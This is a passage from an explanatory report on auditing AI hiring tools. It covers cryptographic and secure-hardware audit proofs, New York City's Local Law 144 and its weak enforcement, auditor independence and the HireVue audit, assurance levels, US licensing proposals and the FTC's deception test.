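In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an audit in which the developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted tests into a sealed program, so neither has to show its material to the other. The program runs the tests and publishes a signed record that links hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result. Later, each user gets a signed reply that links the answer to the same model and its audit result, which goes much of the way towards showing that the live model is the one audited.

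The auditor has to trust the hardware vendor, which in this prototype was Amazon. Uddin and colleagues cite past attacks on Intel's secure hardware, and say that hardware is faster than proofs but requires trust in a manufacturer. Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress their model, which cut its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Their protocol lets a developer test a compressed copy and sell the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from the full model. The attestation doesn't show that the two treat applicants alike.

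| System | Model | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues (zero-knowledge fairness proof) | Four-input statistical model | Under 4 seconds for each of 32 proofs | About two minutes of computing in total |
| FlashProve (zero-knowledge proof of one token) | 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens of text, in batches of 24 | 71 to 93 times the normal time to process the prompt |
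| Sable (proof of a whole reply, without zero knowledge) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 6.4 cents |
| Schnabl and colleagues (secure hardware) | 8 billion parameters | 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on a graphics processor | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 |

The FlashProve figures come from Solberg and Song. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics processors could cut the overhead of their own method to about five times normal.

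If the hiring tool ran on a model like the one Solberg tested, and each application took 4,096 tokens, proving 10,000 decisions would cost $640 and take one GPU almost eleven days. Proving a random sample of 300 from the chain's log would cost about $19 and take under eight hours. But the chain would have to use the integer version for all its applicants, and the proofs could reveal applicants' details to the auditor.

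### From a valid proof to a real decision

Suppose the developer correctly proves that its committed model has an impact ratio of 0.96 on a fixed set of test applications. In that set, 40% of men reach the cut-off score of 70, as do 40% of women without a career break but only 10% of women with one. Only 5% of women in the set have had a career break, so 38.5% of women reach the cut-off overall.

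Among the retail chain's own applicants, 30% of the women have had a career break, so only 31% of women reach the cut-off and the impact ratio falls to 0.78. The model, weights and hash are the same and the proof is still valid, but it concerns a different group of people from the chain's applicants.

Recruiters then decide whom to interview. If they interview 90% of the men who reach the cut-off but only 75% of the women, the final rates are 36% and about 23%, and the impact ratio falls to 0.65. Recruiters make these choices outside the model, so no proof about the model could cover them.

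Bad data can also get into a valid calculation. Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code in the mortgage records, which the software read as a real number, had distorted the fairness gap. They fixed this by publishing rules for cleaning the data. An auditor has to examine such rules, and where the test applications came from, before relying on a proof.

Human review is even harder to verify. Uddin and colleagues concede that cryptography can show that a separate person's key was used to sign off a review, but not that the person thought about it. If the chain says a recruiter checks every rejection, its log might contain a click for each one. Timestamps could show that the clicks came three seconds apart, but the auditor has to watch recruiters work and ask them questions to learn what they do with a score of 68.

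## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

In New York City, how recruiters use a score also helps determine whether the law requires the retail chain to have a bias audit. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

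### Which tools need an audit

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer or employment agency can't screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase that DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits to three situations:

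- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The retail chain needs an audit because it relies on the score alone, interviewing everyone who scores 70 or more. It could use the same software without an audit if its recruiters gave the score no more weight than an applicant's experience and never used the score to overrule their own judgement.

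The law covers screening at any stage after someone applies, for jobs based at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to one. It doesn't cover software that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, the legal duty falls on the employer. The tool's developer may commission an audit and share it with customers, but doesn't have to.

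An auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit it also can't have an employment relationship with the employer or the developer, or a material financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

### What the auditor has to calculate

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Asian women. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

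The median may be far from the employer's cut-off. In the earlier example, men and women had the same average score, but men's scores were more spread out. Half of each sex would score above the overall median, so the city's formula would give an impact ratio of 1.00, but at the chain's cut-off of 70 the ratio would be roughly 0.42. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

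An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary still has to give the group's size, its rate and the reason for leaving it out. The threshold is a share, so it doesn't reliably remove noisy results. One of DCWP's worked examples has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median. Four people are 2.4% of the total, so the auditor has to report their ratio, which is 1.00. If only two of them had scored above the median, it would have been 0.67. In a pool of a million applicants, however, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000.

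Auditors leave applicants whose sex or race is unknown out of the calculations but have to report how many there are. The city forbids auditors from using software to guess the missing details. This avoids labelling errors that can hide a disparity, but it means those applicants remain excluded from the calculations.

The auditor should normally use records of real applicants. An employer can rely on an audit of several employers' pooled records if it contributed some of its own or has never used the tool before. The employers don't need to be hiring for similar jobs. If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The city has never defined "statistically significant" or set any standard for the test data.

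### What the employer has to publish

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their rates and impact ratios, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use such a tool, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days in advance. A general notice in the jobs section is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

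A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although they note that it is unclear whether the law counts violations per system, per applicant or per job posting. The city's lawyers can also sue to make an employer comply.

The law sets no pass mark, and DCWP says employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. In the example with 168 applicants, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and an employer that published that figure would have met its obligation. Keeping the results private would break the law even if they showed equal rates for every group. Discrimination laws still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, rather than DCWP, enforces the local one.

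The council was therefore relying on publicity. In the theory Wright and colleagues describe, job seekers make informed choices, employers fear embarrassment or legal action, and developers respond by selling fairer tools. All of this requires that people can find the audits.

### How many audits could people find?

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked everything the students had found.

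They confirmed audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit report. Students often ran out of time after clicking through nearly twenty pages, and many confused the audits with privacy notices or diversity statements.

The sample came mostly from employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it has little bearing on employers such as restaurants. It was also drawn from a list that included employers the researchers already knew had published audits, which may have raised the 5% figure. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. When the consumer group Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and two supplied audits that the search had missed.

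These figures don't prove that employers broke the law on a mass scale. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, or might give its output too little weight to fall under the law. It might never have heard of the law, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but couldn't calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers had to comply.

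Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used these tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

The published audits were suspiciously good. The 18 employers had published 13 different reports between them, containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyers might reasonably prefer risking a fine to publishing evidence that could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues think their data fit this explanation but can't prove it.

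### What was in the published audits?

By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. They had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because an audit with thirty ratios counts towards the 53% if just one is low, and small groups often produce low ratios by chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women.

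Many audits had more basic problems. Just over half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula because it divides by the highest rate. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law requires the date on which the employer first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86% of the audits. In 62% they couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for, though the law doesn't require that information. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

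About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit provided no evidence of how the tool treats real people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Pooled data also made some audits hard for applicants to interpret. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of software from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. The rules may well permit this, but an applicant reading JetBlue's audit can't tell how much of it concerns JetBlue.

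Pooling can also hide a disparity completely. Suppose the retail chain uses the hiring tool for both shop jobs and head-office jobs:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop jobs | 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Head-office jobs | 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 700 of 2,000 | 700 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

An audit of the pooled figures would report perfect equality, while women applying to head office were selected at two-thirds of the men's rate.

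There is now evidence that averages hide adverse impact on a large scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real decisions that one vendor's algorithms made for many employers, on about 4 million applications for 1,700 positions. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that averages across positions had hidden the pattern. The study wasn't an audit under the New York law, but that law would have allowed an auditor to report only the averages.

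### What did the auditors think?

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 for the companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared it to a first pancake, which usually comes out wrong but has to be made before the better ones.

The interviewees complained most about the definition of a covered tool. While the city was drafting its rules, civil society groups had asked it to drop the words "substantially assist", predicting that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. Auditors then had to persuade potential clients that an audit was worth paying for.

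Auditors who did find clients often struggled to get data. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the developer usually holds the records and has no duty to share them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a developer to get the data. Confidentiality agreements between employers and developers also made access harder. Some clients had collected no data on ethnicity or gender and believed that this made bias impossible. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the population is. Auditors reported that people still inferred race and sex from names, even though this was banned.

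One auditor pointed out that the rules also let anyone acting in bad faith pick the rows of data that gave the best results. The same auditor objected to choosing the comparison group after seeing which group did best. Analysts of disparate impact have traditionally chosen it beforehand.

The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor is. Groves and colleagues found four kinds of work under the law: preparing companies for audits, carrying out audits, advising on how to fix the problems, and certifying that someone else's audit was sound. Some firms did several of these. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice, which they thought an auditor shouldn't do. A few early audits were apparently done by another department of the employer, although the rules disqualify anyone with an employment relationship with the employer.

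The researchers spoke to only some of the firms in a small market, and most of the people they interviewed had a commercial interest in more auditing. The interviewees' accounts are still useful because they describe audits that were never made public. Some also saw benefits that wouldn't show up in a count of reports. One said documents produced for an audit had helped a client's staff feel entitled to a say in how the company used AI.

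### What did the state find when it audited the city?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits, Timko and Schmidt report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. City staff had not used their own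 enforcement workbook for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the 17 problems were at companies that had at least tried to comply in public. The comparison can't show how many other companies had ignored the law.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it received few. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that there had been none by September 2024. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, put the total after two years at two. When state auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, only three reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

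Even a perfect helpline might have received few calls. The city asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but someone whose employer never posted a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used, let alone its name.

Six months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had given the city council some of the reasons for the weak enforcement. Mayuga said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

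The department said in its reply to the state's audit that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This isn't very reassuring, because the department had found one problem where others found 17. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

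By 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early interest in algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. There is still little public sign of penalties under Local Law 144. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

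### Would better enforcement have been enough?

The city could fix the misrouted calls and careless reviews without changing the law. It could also look for violations on its own initiative, though sources disagree about whether the law allows this. Wright and colleagues write that the law does not empower the department to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that proactive enforcement is allowed. The text of the law does not make enforcement depend on a complaint.

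Strict enforcement would produce more audits, but under the same law and rules they would still use the median and pooled averages, and employers would still initially decide whether their tools were covered. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep every audit in a public archive. Registration would let people see which tools had been audited, though an employer could still claim that its tool was exempt. Groves and colleagues want developers to be accountable too, because they hold the data and only they can change the model.

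Missing data and small groups would remain a problem under any audit law. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors publish the range of results that the missing data allow, but the range may be too wide to be of much use.

A pass mark is the most obvious reform, but it would be harder to introduce than it seems. If the council required every impact ratio to be at least 0.8, a fair tool could fail because of chance results in its smallest groups. Employers with poor results would also have even more reason to decide that their tools weren't covered. A workable pass mark would need a minimum group size, an allowance for chance, and someone other than the employer to decide which tools need an audit.

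## Who sells AI audits, and what makes an auditor independent?

New York City's rules disqualify auditors with a stake in the hiring tool, but they don't require any check of an auditor's competence. They also let the tool's developer choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide which product the auditor examines.

### Who sells what

Specialist bias auditors usually examine one product in one setting. ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, says in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that it has audited algorithms in hiring, insurance and housing. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit company Parity, put the number of reputable firms at only 10 to 20 in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

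Large accounting and consulting firms mostly check a company's controls, such as who approves a release and whether staff follow the written procedure. They know how to plan and document an audit, but may have to hire people who understand AI. Many also sell advice, and a firm that helped a developer set up its bias controls would be reviewing its own work if it then audited them.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Transluce focus on the most capable models. Donations can make an evaluator less dependent on developers' fees, but it still needs a developer's permission for internal access, and the developer might refuse that access next time if the report is harsh.

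Insurers can demand audits, though they don't usually carry them out. An insurer that covers the retail chain against discrimination claims could ask for a bias audit before it sells the policy. It would want the audit to be accurate because it may have to pay claims if the audit misses a problem, but it has little reason to care about harms the policy doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms, and argue that audits could provide the standardised data insurers need to cover them.

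Certification bodies sell assessments of whether a company meets a standard. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to control its AI work. ISO helps to write the standard but doesn't certify anyone. A certification body reads the company's documents, checks whether staff follow them and, if the company passes, issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, with yearly checks.

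The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between men and women. The software company could be certified and still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6, provided it had assessed the risk and followed its own process for handling it. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's offices or products, so a buyer needs to check its scope.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers need staff who are competent in AI and must allow enough time for each audit. Under the general rules, they must also stay impartial and can't advise a client on the system they certify, but the client still picks and pays the certifier.

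### How big is the market?

UK official figures cover "AI assurance", which is broader than auditing and includes technical tools for assessing AI systems, according to Burges Salmon's *AI assurance the UK market and government actions DSIT report*. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says the UK market is larger relative to economic activity than those of the US, Germany and France, but that providers struggle to find skilled staff.

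*Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, estimates that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing as it has in the last five years. The figure is gross value added, roughly an industry's sales minus what it spends on supplies. UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, a ministerial statement, puts it at up to £18.8 billion for the same year if the barriers to adoption disappear. That is nearly three times the first estimate, so most of it depends on policies that haven't worked yet.

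Frontier Economics lists four barriers. Applied to the hiring tool, they might look like this:

- **Information asymmetry.** The retail chain can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one, so it won't pay extra for a good one.
- **Positive externalities.** Job applicants benefit from an audit but don't pay for it, so the developer buys less auditing than would be best for everyone.
- **Uncertainty about the AI market.** An audit firm may hesitate to train staff for products that could soon be obsolete.
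- **Coordination failure.** Everyone would gain from a common standard, but nobody wants to adopt one before the others do.

O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost jobs because lawyers feared an audit would uncover a problem the company couldn't fix and end its "plausible deniability". Auditors seldom publish their prices, and because most reports are confidential, clients can't compare the audits themselves either. A cheap audit may therefore look much like a thorough one.

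### When the client chooses the auditor

This arrangement can distort the results even when every auditor is honest. Suppose the hiring tool is biased, and a competent auditor with limited time has a 20% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one auditor has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires five and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the auditors make their mistakes independently.

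The fee also puts pressure on the auditor. Even if the contract guarantees payment whatever the result, the auditor may hope to be hired again next year. The company's brief can matter even more, because the company may use it to steer the auditor to the product most likely to pass. Some clients also want control over the report. Chowdhury told The Markup about turning down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before public release.

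### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software for interviewing and assessing job applicants. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, complained to the FTC about HireVue's use of AI to assess video interviews, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). HireVue said it had done nothing illegal.

In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of the software, which was ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software scored recorded interview answers and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranked the applicants. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

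ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It also reviewed documents on how HireVue built and tested its algorithms. It concluded that the algorithms' scores accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. This doesn't show that people with high scores do the job well. ORCAA left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales, and warned that the use it had audited was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

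The report describes HireVue's tests for bias but gives no impact ratios for the assessments. HireVue counted a ratio above 0.8 as no evidence of a practically significant disparity, provided there were at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. Those minimums are so low that a severe disparity could go unnoticed. For example, if 34% of 50 women and 40% of 350 men pass, the ratio is 0.85, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 1.28.

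The audit did lead to changes. HireVue's software was setting aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates had more often given very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue started scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how many videos went to a human. The report doesn't show whether this raised or lowered the candidates' scores. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were complete.

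In its announcement on 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA's report was about HireVue's ready-made assessments, and its original wording was "The assessments". HireVue's change made the finding sound as if it covered everything the company sold. The announcement did specify that the audit concerned an assessment for early-career candidates, but it called this "a representative use case", a description ORCAA had deliberately avoided.

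Several technology publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue was undermining the whole field by turning ORCAA's analysis into marketing. HireVue replied that it had published the report and said which use case it covered. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and HireVue hadn't limited the auditors' access. O'Neil said she couldn't comment on the audit, so the public never heard whether she thought the announcement was fair.

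HireVue deserves credit for publishing the report, because critics could not have checked its summary without it. But the word "representative" was misleading. HireVue also announced that it would keep working with ORCAA, which gave the auditor a commercial reason not to object, whether or not that influenced anyone. HireVue later hired another outside firm, DCI Consulting Group, to audit its algorithms for bias.

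### Remedies and what they cost

**Assignment and pooled funding.** A public body could assign the auditor, so that the developer couldn't shop around. Companies could also pay into a common fund, so that the auditor wouldn't depend on one client. Pollution control offers good evidence for this approach. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists including Esther Duflo assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories than auditors hired by the factories themselves, as was usual, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Fairness claims are also harder to re-check than chimney emissions. For AI, a public body would need the expertise to match auditors to systems,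 and companies would have to agree on how to share the cost.

An accreditation body can check auditors' skills and expel bad auditors. Deborah Raji proposes an oversight board that would certify auditors and set audit standards, according to Stanford HAI. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The UK is starting with individual auditors. Its government also considered certifying audit processes and accrediting firms, but treats these as longer-term goals, according to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third-party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, is working to develop the profession.

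Accreditation can keep new firms out of a market that already has too few. It also depends on knowing what a good audit looks like. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An accreditation board can check an auditor's training and finances, but it can't hold auditors to a test that nobody has developed.

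An auditor who is liable to people harmed by a careless report has a strong reason to check more carefully. Insurance against such claims would make audits more expensive, though, and small firms and non-profits might leave the market. Auditors who stayed might write opinions so narrow that nobody could sue over them.

If a developer has to rotate auditors every few years, no auditor can count on keeping the client indefinitely, and each new one may notice what the last one missed. But each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning, and a small market may not have a qualified replacement.

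**Published scope statements** cost little, and any developer could adopt them immediately. The HireVue case shows their weakness, because ORCAA's scope statement was clear and public but HireVue's announcement still gave a different impression. A contract could fix this by giving the auditor the right to correct the client in public.

**Protection for uninvited researchers.** Researchers who audit a system uninvited don't need the company's goodwill, but they may be sued. Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbours" for good-faith work that follows established practice. Legislators would have to define good faith tightly enough to exclude data thieves. If they protected only certified auditors, a newspaper that tested the hiring tool with invented applications might not be protected.

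### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much an independent auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in their January 2026 paper on auditing companies whose models are at most a year behind the best.

| Level | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on information from the company | A baseline for all such companies |
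| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than AAL-2, but not yet feasible | Research and early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company, but not yet feasible | Research, with pilots later |

For the hiring tool, an auditor at a low level might accept the retail chain's log of decisions as complete, while one at the highest level would have to rule out that the chain had doctored it. The labels would have helped HireVue's readers, who had no simple way to tell how much ORCAA had accepted without checking.

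A high level doesn't make an auditor independent, so the paper proposes separate safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, use standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop around, and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

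Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. That doesn't refute the argument, and the people who know most about auditing are often those who do it, but legislators should also consult people who don't sell audits.

### Should auditors need a licence?

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the biggest AI developers when its governor signed a law in July 2026. The law applies to developers that build the most capable models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Auditors must have demonstrated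 competence, including expertise in the safety of such models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company that promises little could have an easier audit. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

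The most detailed licensing plan is in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The auditor couldn't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee couldn't depend on the result.

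Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which is much harder to judge than whether the company had kept its promises. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No audit technique alone can settle whether safeguards meet that standard, because people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of disaster against everyday benefits.

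To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. It would lose its licence if models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. However, the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over the catastrophes they are supposed to help prevent. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". The main incentive for verifiers to be rigorous would therefore be the threat of losing their licence, and developers would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

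The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes another weak point in the bill, the office that would issue the licences. The bill would also stop states from imposing audit requirements of this kind, including the one in Illinois. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The AI company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would need no licence and could certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*), and the department could never set standards for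 them.

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Some audits by unlicensed auditors in New York City were worthless, which supports part of this concern. Licensed auditors would also compete on price, but they would have to meet a minimum standard and could lose their licences. Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

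A third approach is to reward companies that volunteer for audits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes state proposals, including California's SB 813, that would give companies some legal immunity if outside panels certified that they met safety standards. In June 2026 the lawmakers behind SB 813 and a related bill were working on joint standards for assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Immunity would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also give them more reason to prefer a lenient certifier.

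### Outside assessors in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires outside assessment for some high-risk systems, such as AI in many medical devices. National authorities designate the assessors, called notified bodies, and check their competence and independence. The Act also treats hiring tools as high-risk but lets their developers assess their own compliance, so a European version of the hiring tool could meet the Act's requirements without a third-party audit.

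The EU is stricter with the largest online platforms. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois law with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which these platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, can't charge a fee that depends on the result and can't serve for more than ten years in a row.

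## When does the FTC treat a claim about an AI system as deceptive?

The developer of a hiring tool decides what to claim about it on its website, no matter who audits the tool. If the claim that the tool is "accurate and free of bias" misleads customers, the FTC can act against the developer under Section 5 of the FTC Act, even if nobody has audited the tool.

### The deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a policy statement on deception. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

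1. It is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

Under the first condition, the FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was misled. It considers an advertisement's overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. If the developer put "free of bias" at the top of its website and "tested on one customer's applicants" at the bottom, the website might still be deceptive.

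The FTC judges the second condition from the viewpoint of the people the seller is addressing. For the hiring tool, that is a reasonable personnel manager, who may know a lot about recruitment and little about statistics. If a claim has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This matters for the developer's slogan, which a buyer could take in at least seven ways. The seller isn't liable for outlandish readings, such as taking "Danish pastry" to mean pastry made in Denmark.

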